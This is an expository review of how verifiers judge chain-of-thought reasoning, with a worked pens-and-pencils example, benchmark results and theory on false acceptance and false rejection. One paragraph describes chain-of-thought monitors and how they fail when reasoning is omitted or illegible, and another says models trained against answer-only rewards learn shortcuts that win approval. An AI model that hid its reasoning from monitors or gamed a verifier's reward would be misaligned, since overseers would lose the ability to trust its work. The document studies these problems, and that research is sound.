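# Faithfulness of Verifier Judgements on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

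## What does a verifier of written reasoning do?

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it gives its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined the term and found that the largest models of the day more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when the prompt held a few examples with the working written out. Developers now train reasoning models to work at length in a chain of thought before they act or answer (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

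A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a chain, or a single step of it, is sound. Chains can be long, fluent and wrong, and few people have time to read them closely, so there is a demand for automatic judgement. But a verifier that passes a chain because the prose is confident, or because the final number looks plausible, may be right much of the time and still give its user no information about the reasoning. Its judgement is faithful when the verdict depends on whether each step follows from what the step relies on. (Whether the chain reflects how the model really reached its answer is a different matter, the faithfulness of the chain.)

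### Premises and errors in a small example

A school buys 12 boxes of 8 pens and 5 packs of 6 pencils, gives 15 pens away, and shares the rest equally among 37 pupils. How many items does each pupil get? The table shows a sound five-step chain next to the same chain with a mistake in step 1 that carries through the later steps.

| Step | Sound chain | Chain with a slip | Relies on | Status after the slip |
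|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 98 | the question | native error |
| 2 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 6 = 30 | the question | correct |
| 3 | 96 − 15 = 81 | 98 − 15 = 83 | step 1 and the question | accumulation error |
| 4 | 81 + 30 = 111 | 83 + 30 = 113 | steps 2 and 3 | accumulation error |
| 5 | 111 / 37 = 3 | 113 / 37 ≈ 3.05 | step 4 and the question | accumulation error |

Each step uses only a few of the earlier results. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls these the step's premises. It defines them as a set of results that is enough for a verifier to check the step, but would not be enough if any one were removed. Step 4 adds 81 and 30, so its premises are steps 3 and 2. Step 1 was needed to get 81, but it is not a premise of step 4 because step 3 already incorporates its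 result. The definition covers only earlier steps, but it is convenient to count the facts that a step takes from the question as premises too.

In the dependency graph, each step is a point, and an arrow runs from each premise to the step that uses it. Arrows run from step 1 to step 3, from steps 2 and 3 to step 4, and from step 4 to step 5. No path leads from a step back to itself.

The graph shows which steps the slip affects. Step 1 is a native error, meaning that the mistake is in the step itself. Steps 3, 4 and 5 contain no mistake of their own, since 98 − 15 is 83, but each depends on a wrong premise. Mukherjee and colleagues introduced the term accumulation error for this case. They first judge each step on its own, then trace the graph and relabel any step that passed but has a wrong premise. A step with an accumulation error also counts as a wrong premise for later steps, so the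 label spreads along the arrows as far as step 5. Step 2 does not depend on step 1 and is still correct, so a verifier that marked every step after the first mistake as wrong would misjudge it.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pens cannot usefully be split, so a model might reasonably end the faulty chain by dividing 113 by 37 to get 3 with 2 left over, and conclude that each pupil gets 3, which is the right answer. A program that only compares the final number with an answer key would accept both this chain and the sound one, although four of the five steps in this chain are wrong.

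Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the faults in a small model's right-answer solutions into six types. Some are accidents of arithmetic, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct. Some errors don't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but the problem asks only for |x|. The most common fault, 34 of the 131 they counted, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, for example dividing by x without ruling out zero. The model also inferred general rules from a few cases, or assumed that a triangle was equilateral when the optimal triangle happened to be equilateral. The last type, the "Miracle Step", is a jump to the correct expression without a derivation.

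Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer in such cases. They had it answer without any working and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely ones. It was for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. This shows that the model can reach a correct answer without the chain, although 64 guesses is a generous allowance. The experiment leaves open where the answers came from, but the researchers think memory of the training data is a likely contributor.

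Chains of thought sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, more often on harder problems. Wei and colleagues (2022) read 50 chains with right answers to GSM8K problems and found only two that had reached them by coincidence. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 1,700 chains with right final answers. The experts found flawed steps in 521 of them: 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for the competition problems of MATH, and, for the Olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, 32.2% and 51.8%. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reported the same fault across a range of open models, datasets and sampling methods.

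Those figures come from models that are now old. Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 problems, and found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of the 25 from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They had chosen these problems because their small model never solved them soundly, so these rates don't apply to mathematics in general. More recently, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models, whereas earlier work had found that it widens with size. The most likely interpretation is that a model reaches right answers through unsound reasoning mostly on questions near the limit of what it can do.

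### What verifiers are for

Verifiers are most often used to choose among answers. A model writes many solutions to one problem, a verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) lists about forty ways to build verifiers for this purpose. The possible gain is large. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that choosing perfectly among the pooled attempts of all systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test for AI agents, would solve 98.9% of the tasks. The paper uses a single verifier to choose among attempts, track an agent's progress on its task, and supply rewards in training.

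A verifier has to be more reliable when it is used to train a model than when it is used to choose among candidates. To choose well, it only has to score the good candidate above the others, and a rough estimate of quality may be enough. Training moves the model toward whatever earns reward, so the model can learn any feature that wins the verifier's approval without good reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer has this flaw because, as Mang and colleagues point out, a remembered answer earns the same reward as a derived one, which reinforces the shortcut.

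Verifiers are also relevant to the oversight of AI systems. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors that read a model's chain and flag suspicious behaviour, so that people or software can block the action or investigate it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can fail. The chain may leave out the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that nobody can follow, or it may be clear and the monitor may still misjudge it. Better judgement helps in the third case, but it cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote down, and Korbak and colleagues accept that chains are incomplete records. Monitors also differ from verifiers as defined here, because they look for signs of misbehaviour rather than steps that do not follow.

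### The main kinds

The simplest verifier compares the final answer with a known one and ignores the reasoning. Verifiers that check the reasoning differ mainly in how much of the chain they evaluate at once and in what produces the judgement.

In whole-chain verification, a language model reads the entire chain in one pass and returns a verdict, often with a critique, a written account of what is wrong and where. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave such judges an Olympiad problem with a proof and asked them to label the proof correct or incorrect and explain why.

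A process reward model (PRM) scores each step in a chain of reasoning. In the basic form that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) describes, the model takes in the problem and the chain up to a given step and returns a number between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold, and a step that scores below it counts as wrong.

Decomposed verification checks parts of the chain in separate calls to the verifier. Mukherjee and colleagues, for instance, have a language model find the premises of each step and then judge the step's logic against those premises only. For step 4 of the faulty chain, the verifier would be given 83 and 30 and would judge whether 113 follows.

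A formal checker is a program, such as the proof assistant Lean, that accepts a proof only if every inference obeys fixed rules. It would reject 12 × 8 = 98 every time. It would also accept 12 × 9 = 108, even though the boxes hold 8 pens, because it checks only the formal statement and not whether that statement matches the original problem. Using a formal checker on written reasoning therefore requires first translating the ordinary language into formal statements, a task known as autoformalisation. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that in a system built on Lean, the program checks the proofs, but the language model writes the statements they prove.

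### Measuring a verifier

A verifier can err by accepting an unsound chain or step (false acceptance) or by rejecting a sound one (false rejection). These terms are clearer than the usual ones, which have no settled meaning. Naik and colleagues use "false positive" for a sound proof that the judge rejects, while Mang and colleagues use it for a correct answer with unsound reasoning.

A verifier can reject a flawed chain without finding the flaw. If it fails the school chain because it objects to step 2, it has reached the right verdict for a bad reason. Many tests therefore require the verifier to locate the first error, and ProcessBench is the best known of them. It contains 3,400 chains that twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote for problems from the four sets named above. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each chain or recorded that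 there was none. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. Three experts first reviewed each chain, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded any chain on which no three experts agreed. They lost about 30% of the material overall, so the test probably lacks many of the cases that are hardest to judge. Of the remaining chains, 1,179 are sound and 2,221 are flawed.

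ProcessBench does not label steps after the first error, on the ground that it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a wrong value is correct. Others label those steps, but by different rules. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later test built from Olympiad-level problems, marks any step that derives from a mistake as wrong. On the faulty school chain, ProcessBench would record only step 1, Hard2Verify would mark steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 wrong without distinction, and Mukherjee and colleagues would separate the native error from the other three. Step-level scores are therefore not comparable across these conventions.

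Precision is the share of a verifier's picks that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that it picks. Suppose a verifier names steps 1, 2 and 3 as the premises of step 4, but only two of them are real premises. If step 4 has no other premises, the verifier's recall is 100% and its precision is two thirds. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall here, because a step can still be checked with an unneeded premise but not with a missing one.

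The usual F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ProcessBench uses the name "F1" for the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of sound chains that the verifier passes and *b* is the share of flawed chains in which it correctly identifies the first error. Like the usual F1, this score stays low unless both values are high.

The difference can be large. For example, a verifier might judge 100 sound chains and 100 flawed ones. It passes 90 of the sound chains. Among the flawed ones, it locates the first error in 60, rejects 20 but points to the wrong step, and passes 20. Its false rejection rate is 10% and its false acceptance rate is 20%. The usual F1 for spotting flawed chains is 84%, but the ProcessBench score is 72%, because *a* is 90% and *b* is 60%. A verifier that passed everything would score zero on ProcessBench but would have a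 balanced accuracy of 50%, which is the arithmetic mean of its accuracies on sound and flawed chains.

Pandit and colleagues call the ProcessBench measure "Balanced F1" to prevent the confusion, but the old name is still used, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) compute an F1 from precision and recall on the same chains, so their numbers are not comparable with the others. They report that most long-reasoning models already scored above 90 at detecting whether a ProcessBench chain contains any error, and closer to 80 at identifying the exact step.

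## What makes a verifier's judgement faithful?

Researchers use "faithful" in several senses. *C2-Faith* (2026) applies it to a chain that really supports its answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, apply it to a chain that reflects the model's internal reasoning. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), a faithful judge's verdict does not change with the supposed author or date of a text. A verifier can do well by one of these definitions and badly by the others.

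### Four properties that come apart

A verifier's judgement is faithful if it depends on the deductive structure of the chain. Faithfulness is separate from whether the verdict is correct, whether the critique identifies the real error, and whether the chain reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Suppose a verifier rejects every chain whose answer is not a whole number. It will reject the school chain in which 12 × 8 = 98, because that chain ends in 3.05. The verdict is correct, but the verifier did not check the multiplication, and its critique would point to the division in step 5, which introduces no new error.

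A verifier can also be faithful and still reach the wrong verdict. If it checks each step against what the step relies on, but misreads the question as 12 boxes of 9 pens, it will reject the sound chain and report a nonexistent error in step 1. Its judgement is still faithful because the verdict depends on whether each step is supported, and correcting the misreading would correct the verdict.

A verifier can write a good critique and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, it might write that step 1 should give 96, then pass the chain because 3.05 is close enough to 3. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that counted a critique as good whenever its verdict was right. The critique was good but the verdict wrong in 14.6% of cases, and the verdict was right but the critique poor in 26.0%. Nearly a third of the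 right verdicts came with a poor critique. Tang and colleagues consider a critique good if it leads to a better solution, which is a looser standard than naming the real error.

Whether the chain reflects the computation depends on the model that wrote it, not on the verifier. A model may compute 12 × 8 as 98 and accurately write down what it did. If a verifier passes this chain because it reads well, the other three properties all fail. A model may also remember the answer and compose a flawless derivation afterwards, which a verifier should pass. Among 1,183 chains, Shen and colleagues' annotators judged 189 with wrong answers to be faithful to the model's reasoning and 185 with right answers to be unfaithful to it. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so the annotators relied on signs in the text, most often a skipped step. A skipped step is also a fault in the argument, so these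 labels partly mix two of the properties.

### Tests on the school chain

We can test whether a verdict depends on a chain's structure by editing the chain and seeing whether the verdict changes. Each edit in the table starts from the sound chain, which runs 96, 30, 81, 111 and 3.

| Change to the sound chain | What a faithful verifier does |
|---|---|
| Swap steps 1 and 2 | still passes it |
| Reword step 1 as "twelve boxes of eight make 96 pens" | still passes it |
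| Write 96 − 15 = 83, then 83 + 30 = 111 | rejects it, although the answer is still 3 |
| Delete step 2 | reports that the chain never derives 30 |
| Write 12 × 8 = 98 and carry it through | rejects it and blames step 1 |

No arrow joins steps 1 and 2 in the dependency graph, so swapping them leaves every premise before the step that uses it. If steps 3 and 4 were swapped, however, the chain would use 81 before deriving it, and a verifier could fairly mark this as an error.

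In the third row, two mistakes cancel. 96 − 15 is 81, not 83, and 83 + 30 is 113, not 111, but the last step still divides the correct total, 111, by 37. A verifier that relies on the final answer will pass this chain. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for mathematics and engineering, includes a subset of such solutions, with correct results but flawed derivations, and its evaluation prompt requires separate verdicts on the process and the result. A faithful verifier should also identify step 3 as the first error, not just detect that the chain contains one.

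Deleting step 2 tests coverage. *C2-Faith* treats coverage and the validity of individual steps as separate requirements, since a chain can leave out essential reasoning even when every step is valid, or be complete and still contain an invalid inference. How large an omission must be to count as a gap is partly a matter of convention, because a reader who can multiply 5 by 6 in their head may not need that step. But if a verifier fills in the 30 without saying so, its verdict applies to the repaired chain rather than the one it was given.

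Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, give a formula for the requirement that irrelevant changes leave a verdict alone. They study language models that rank summaries. Let *X* be the texts, *C* the cues that carry no evidence (such as a label naming the source), *r* the ranking and *e* the judge's explanation. The judge is cue-invariant if

Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*) and E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*],

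where φ stands for measurable properties of the explanation. To test this, they show the judge the same summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels, an uninformative badge, and swapped labels that they later correct. If the ranking moves, they call it outcome anchoring. If the explanation moves, they call it rationale anchoring, and this can happen while the ranking stays the same.

For a verifier of reasoning, *X* would contain the content of the steps and the links between them, while *C* would contain the wording, length, tone, and the order of independent steps. This division depends on the task. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) considers judges that only have to decide whether an answer is correct. In that task, the chain itself should not affect the verdict.

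Invariance is not enough for faithfulness, because a verifier that passes every chain is invariant. Such a verifier would fail the last three tests in the table, where the verdict has to change. Language models can also give different verdicts on repeated runs, so a single changed verdict proves little. A fair test needs many runs on many chains.

### What counts as a premise?

These tests assume that someone knows which steps rely on which. Mukherjee and colleagues write their definition of premises as two conditions on the set *P*ᵢ of earlier steps that a step *s*ᵢ relies on:

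- Verifiability: *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ) = 1.
- Minimality: *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ \ {*s*ⱼ}) = 0 for every *s*ⱼ in *P*ᵢ.

Here *F* is 1 if the step is verifiable from the given set and 0 otherwise. For step 4 of the sound chain, steps 2 and 3 together meet both conditions.

A step can have more than one minimal premise set. Suppose the chain also contains a cross-check that counts the pens as 10 × 8 + 2 × 8 = 96. Step 3 uses the 96, which either the original multiplication or the cross-check can supply, so each is a minimal premise set by itself. The choice can affect the labels. If the cross-check reached 96 through faulty reasoning, step 3 would have an accumulation error in the graph that links it to the cross-check and be correct in the other.

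A more serious problem is that *F* depends on the verifier. Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as a function that "estimates" whether a step is verifiable. A verifier that can manage only one operation at a time needs both 81 and 30 to confirm step 4. A stronger verifier that can see the question can calculate 12 × 8 − 15 + 5 × 6 = 111 and needs neither. For the stronger verifier, steps 2 and 3 fail the minimality condition, so the premise set of step 4 is empty. The premise sets of all the other steps are empty too, so the graph has no arrows. This definition therefore captures less of the chain's structure as the verifier becomes more capable.

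People also disagree about whether one statement follows from another. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected five annotations for each chain in REVEAL, a benchmark built from general question-answering tasks. Krippendorff's alpha for agreement on the logical steps was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They moved 18% of the answers to a separate set because too few annotators agreed on at least one step.

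One remedy is to decide in advance how large an inference each step may make, such as one arithmetic operation or one named rule. Proof assistants do this by design. For ordinary prose, someone has to choose the limit, and two reasonable choices can give different graphs.

The kind of verifier that will use the premises also matters. Logically, an extra premise does no harm. But Mukherjee and colleagues built their method on the observation that irrelevant context makes language models worse at word problems, so an extra premise may still mislead a verifier that is a language model.

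### Steps after an error

Jacovi and colleagues judge facts and logic separately. An attribution step brings in knowledge that needs an outside source, and is correct if the source fully supports it. A logical step is correct if it follows from the question and the steps before it, assuming their facts are true. Some steps are both. Irrelevant steps do not invalidate a chain.

In one of their examples, a chain states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct. Mukherjee and colleagues would have to call the conclusion an accumulation error if they counted a false fact as an error.

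Jacovi and colleagues therefore still judge logical steps that come after a false fact, but they treat the correctness of logical steps after a logical error as undefined. This avoids having to decide whether 98 − 15 = 83 is right. But it also leaves step 2 undefined, because step 2 comes after the error in step 1, even though 5 × 6 = 30 has nothing to do with the boxes of pens. Step 2 would be labelled correct if it came first, so its label depends on the order of two independent steps, which the swapping test rules out.

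*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) similarly lets the verifier output anything after the first fault, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues continue to label every step. The difference hardly matters when the task is only to accept or reject a chain, because one bad step is enough to reject it, but it does matter for repair. Someone fixing the school chain would want to know that step 2 can stay as it is and that steps 3 to 5 only need new numbers. However, individual labels require a dependency graph, which is difficult to define.

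### The trade between false acceptance and false rejection

The simpler convention lets Balcan and colleagues prove results about how well a verifier can learn. Their verifier is a function *h* that takes a problem *x* and a sequence of steps (τ₁, …, τₗ) and returns YES or NO. YES means the last step is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct. To judge a whole chain, one runs *h* on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The chain passes if every output is YES, and otherwise the first NO marks the first error. The model does not address coverage or whether a chain makes progress, so a list of true but pointless sums about pens would pass.

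The learner starts with a class *H* of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. In each round, it receives a problem and a chain of reasoning and predicts which step is the first faulty one, or that there is none. An expert then reveals the actual first faulty step, if any. Predicting too late a step accepts a faulty one, which is a false acceptance (a "soundness mistake" in the paper). Predicting too early a step is a false rejection (a "completeness mistake").

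If accepting a bad step and rejecting a good one count equally as mistakes, the learner can take a majority vote among the candidate verifiers in *H* that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂|*H*| mistakes. A learner that must never accept a bad step has to reject every step that any remaining candidate rejects, and a false rejection may eliminate only one candidate. For some classes, no such learner can guarantee fewer than |*H*| − 1 mistakes.

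The main theorem covers the cases between these extremes. Let *k* be the number of false acceptances the learner may make. Balcan and colleagues imagine an adversary who picks each question and then reveals whichever answer makes the learner wrong, while staying consistent with some candidate in *H*. Their measure *m*, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, is roughly the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on a learner that makes at most *k* false acceptances. They prove that some learner keeps to this limit and makes at most *m* mistakes in total, and that no deterministic learner with the same limit can guarantee fewer than *m*.

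For a class of *n* candidates, *m* can be no larger than the biggest whole number that satisfies

1 + *m* + C(*m*, 2) + … + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ *n*,

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *m*. With a million candidates, the limit is 999,999 mistakes if the learner may never accept a bad step, and 1,413 if it may do so once. For some classes the drop is even steeper. Suppose exactly one of *n* possible steps is bad and each candidate names a different one. A learner that may never accept it can end up rejecting *n* − 1 good steps. A learner with one false acceptance to spend can accept everything until the bad step gets through, and then it knows which one it is. It makes one mistake in total.

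When a verifier filters a model's steps one at a time, a false rejection leads to another attempt or, at worst, an "I don't know", while a false acceptance puts an error into the chain. Balcan and colleagues show that the rate of wrong chains depends on the verifier's false acceptances. This justifies stricter limits on them, though the example suggests that a limit of zero can have serious drawbacks.

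These results assume that a perfect verifier is among the candidates and that an expert is available during training. Both assumptions are hard to meet for open-ended reasoning. But the bounds hold for any sequence of chains consistent with that perfect verifier, even if an adversary chooses the sequence. A learner that kept relying on fluent style could not satisfy the bounds, because the adversary could keep presenting fluent errors.

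### Can a verifier judge by solving the problem itself?

A verifier can check a solution by solving the problem again and comparing answers, in the purest case without seeing the working. *ODSA* (2026) includes a verifier prompt that supplies only the problem and the final answer, and tells the model to try to refute the answer and, if that fails, to solve the problem itself. This may be a good way to judge answers, but the verdict cannot depend on steps the verifier has not seen. Nor does the verdict depend on the steps if the verifier has the chain but ignores it. Such a verifier would handle swapping and rewording perfectly, but it would also pass the chain containing the error 96 − 15 = 83.

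Some researchers treat re-solving as a fault. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check afterwards to screen out models that wrote a new solution instead of criticising the given one. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, saw reasoning models do the same when asked to verify steps, sometimes without giving a usable verdict.

It is reasonable to argue, however, that a separate solution helps a verifier, because without something to compare against it may accept a mistake. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a critic that looked only at a student's solution approved it, while one that had first studied a reference solution located the error. Checking and solving are also hard to separate, since checking 12 × 8 = 96 means multiplying 12 by 8.

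The faithfulness of a verifier's judgement depends on what the verifier compares. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, the step verifier receives only the entry under review and the entries it declares as dependencies. It has its own tools to rederive quantities. Its verdict can be faithful despite this limited context, because it tests whether the step follows from its premises. Comparing final answers does not test this. Comparing the chain line by line with the verifier's own solution is also risky, because sound solutions differ. For example, a pupil who adds 96 and 30 to get 126 and then subtracts 15 has made no mistake, but 126 appears nowhere in the five-step chain.

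It is less clear whether a verifier has to be able to solve the problem. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* argues that judging a chain usually takes more ability than judging an answer, so a model that cannot tell whether the answer is right is a doubtful judge of the reasoning. Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic. They had three models verify their own solutions, and each model consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But this is a low bar, because a verifier could match the share written correctly by passing every step. To exceed it, a model only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones.

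*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measures how much of a verifier's success comes from solving the problem itself. One model proposes eight answers to a multiple-choice question about a long video, and a verifier watches the video and picks one. The same verifier then answers without seeing the proposals. The "Selection Increment" is its accuracy when picking minus its accuracy when answering alone. On one benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 beat a majority vote among the proposals by 7.94 points, but it scored another 1.08 points higher when it answered alone, so its gain over the vote doesn't by itself show good verification. The increment doesn't measure a verifier's quality either, since it was largest for verifiers that solved poorly alone.

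The verifiers in that experiment chose among answers, not chains, but the same control would work for chains. A researcher would give the verifier the problem and the final answer without the steps, then compare its verdicts with those it gives when it can read the steps. The test should use chains with right answers and faulty steps, because a verifier that only solves the problem will wrongly accept these chains whether or not it sees the steps.

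## Do language models asked to check a whole chain follow its logic?

Mittal and Arike's *C2-Faith* tests whether judges follow a chain's logic by planting a mistake in a sound chain and checking whether a judge finds it. The judges are prompted general-purpose language models with no special training as verifiers.

### One altered step

The chains come from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems as correct, neutral or wrong. Mittal and Arike kept 450 chains of 8 to 30 steps in which every step was marked correct. In each chain, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. The model might turn "add 19x" into "subtract 19x" or apply the wrong rule. The other steps, including the last, stayed the same, so a chain that had ended in the right answer still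 did.

Three models from 2025 served as judges. In one task, the judge received the altered step and the steps before it, and decided whether the altered step followed from them. In the other, it received the whole chain and had to name the first step that did not follow, or report none. The judges repeated both tasks on the original chains to provide a count of false rejections.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
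|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: altered step rejected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: sound step rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole chain: altered chain rejected | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole chain: altered step located | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole chain: sound chain rejected | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, but it also rejected almost three times as many sound ones as the other two. The whole-chain results are worse. A judge that objects to half of the sound chains would probably still object to many of them after an edit, regardless of what the edit was. This helps to explain why 26% to 33% of the altered chains were rejected for the wrong step. On average, the judges placed the error 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early, and Mittal and Arike suggest that they settle on the first step that looks suspicious.

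The test itself may cause some of the false rejections. As printed, the prompts for both tasks include the steps but not the problem. In the school chain, the step 96 − 15 = 81 subtracts the 15 pens given away, which only the problem mentions. A judge that hasn't seen the problem can reasonably object that the 15 is unexplained. But leaving out the problem also makes it hard for a judge to solve it independently and compare answers, so its verdict has to come from the steps.

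Leaving the later steps unchanged can also make it unclear which step is wrong. If step 3 of the school chain became 96 + 15 = 111, step 4 would still add 30 to 81, and a reader could blame step 4 for using a number that the chain never derived. This contradiction may make the mistake easier to notice than a natural one that the model carries forward. The ambiguity cannot explain why the judges tended to pick a step that was too early, though, because it would lead them to pick a later one.

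The wording of the altered step also seems to affect whether the judge catches the error. o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of the edits that only changed a number or an operator, but 81% of the 37 that reworded the step more heavily. The errors it missed were in steps with fewer mathematical symbols and more phrases such as "just need". The judge may check formulas but accept prose without checking it, or the errors in prose may have been subtler. Mittal and Arike acknowledge that the edits vary in quality, and if an edit left a step valid, the judge would have been right to accept it.

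### Missing steps

To test coverage, Mittal and Arike randomly deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps and asked the same judges to score each chain's completeness from 0 to 4. This prompt did include the problem. The average scores were between 3.75 and 3.90 with 10% of the middle steps deleted, and still between 2.91 and 3.29 with 70% deleted.

These scores are partly defensible, because a 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present, and the "middle" is only about 60% of the chain. In a chain of 13 steps, the median length, deleting 70% of the middle removes six steps and leaves seven. A reader may be able to supply some of those six easily. A 2, which means that several important steps are missing, would usually be a better description, but the scale is not precise enough to rule out a 3.

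The reference scores also have problems, because they come from GPT-4.1, one of the judges, rather than from people. To produce them, GPT-4.1 also saw the original chain and a list of the deleted steps. Mittal and Arike point out that o4-mini's scores were closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's own scores as a judge, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results. Comparing GPT-4.1's scores with and without the extra information is more informative. At 70% deletion, its average score was 2.17 with the information and 2.95 without it. The list may have pushed the score down, but it is more likely that the model overlooks gaps when the remaining text is coherent.

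### Right answers with bad reasons

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models judge their own explanations. In one test, a model answers a question correctly but gives a wrong explanation, without hinting that it is wrong. In a separate call, the same model sees the question and the response, and must say whether the answer is right but the reasoning is incorrect or misleading. The expected reply is always yes, and random guessing would give that reply half the time.

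The models answered yes in 79% of cases overall. GPT-4o answered yes every time, GPT-5.2 in 83% of cases and GPT-5 in 47%. In a similar test that used correct answers with incomplete explanations, the overall rate was 46%, slightly below chance.

Nobody independently checked whether the explanations were bad, so these results don't establish that GPT-5 accepts bad reasoning whenever the answer is right. When GPT-5 replies no, it may have missed a flaw, or it may have written a sound explanation despite the instruction. GPT-4o's perfect score is also hard to interpret, since a model that plants obvious errors or tends to reply yes would score well.

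The prompt's example of an incomplete explanation is in fact sufficient. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that one would also have to rule out other divisors, such as 5, but every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. A judge that called the explanation complete would be correct and would still count as inconsistent. The 46% is therefore weak evidence about judges, although it points the same way as the coverage scores.

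High agreement between writer and judge does not show that a model is reliable either. In a medical case study, the models that agreed with themselves more often across twelve such tests also reproduced more of the mistakes in a set that clinicians had confirmed as errors.

### Natural mistakes in hard proofs

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make themselves. Pandit and colleagues collected natural errors for Hard2Verify. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, and kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps and marked 780 of them incorrect. Most of the problems are open-ended, so comparing final answers is of little help to a judge.

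Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. On the step labels, the Balanced F1 was 85.8 for GPT-5, 83.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68.1 for o4-mini and 24.7 for GPT-4.1. The weaker verifiers scored badly because they marked nearly every step as correct. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, and a verifier's separate accuracies on correct and incorrect steps can be calculated from the two scores. By this calculation, GPT-4.1 passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the incorrect ones, while o4-mini caught about 52% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5's accuracies were 94% and 79%, presumably on correct and incorrect steps respectively.

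GPT-4.1 had rejected 83% of the altered steps in *C2-Faith*, so a judge's success at catching planted errors in easier mathematics is weak evidence that it will catch natural errors in hard proofs. Part of the drop on Hard2Verify comes from its rule that a step is wrong if it depends on an earlier error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which gives the judge the same rule. A judge that misses one error will therefore tend to miss every step that depends on it. The rule does not explain the whole drop, because by the same calculation GPT-4.1 passed about 80% of the solutions that contained at least one error.

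Pandit and colleagues examined flawed steps that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted as correct. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but had shown it only at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases and left one out. Both models proved something true but less than what they claimed, so these are failures of coverage as much as of logic.

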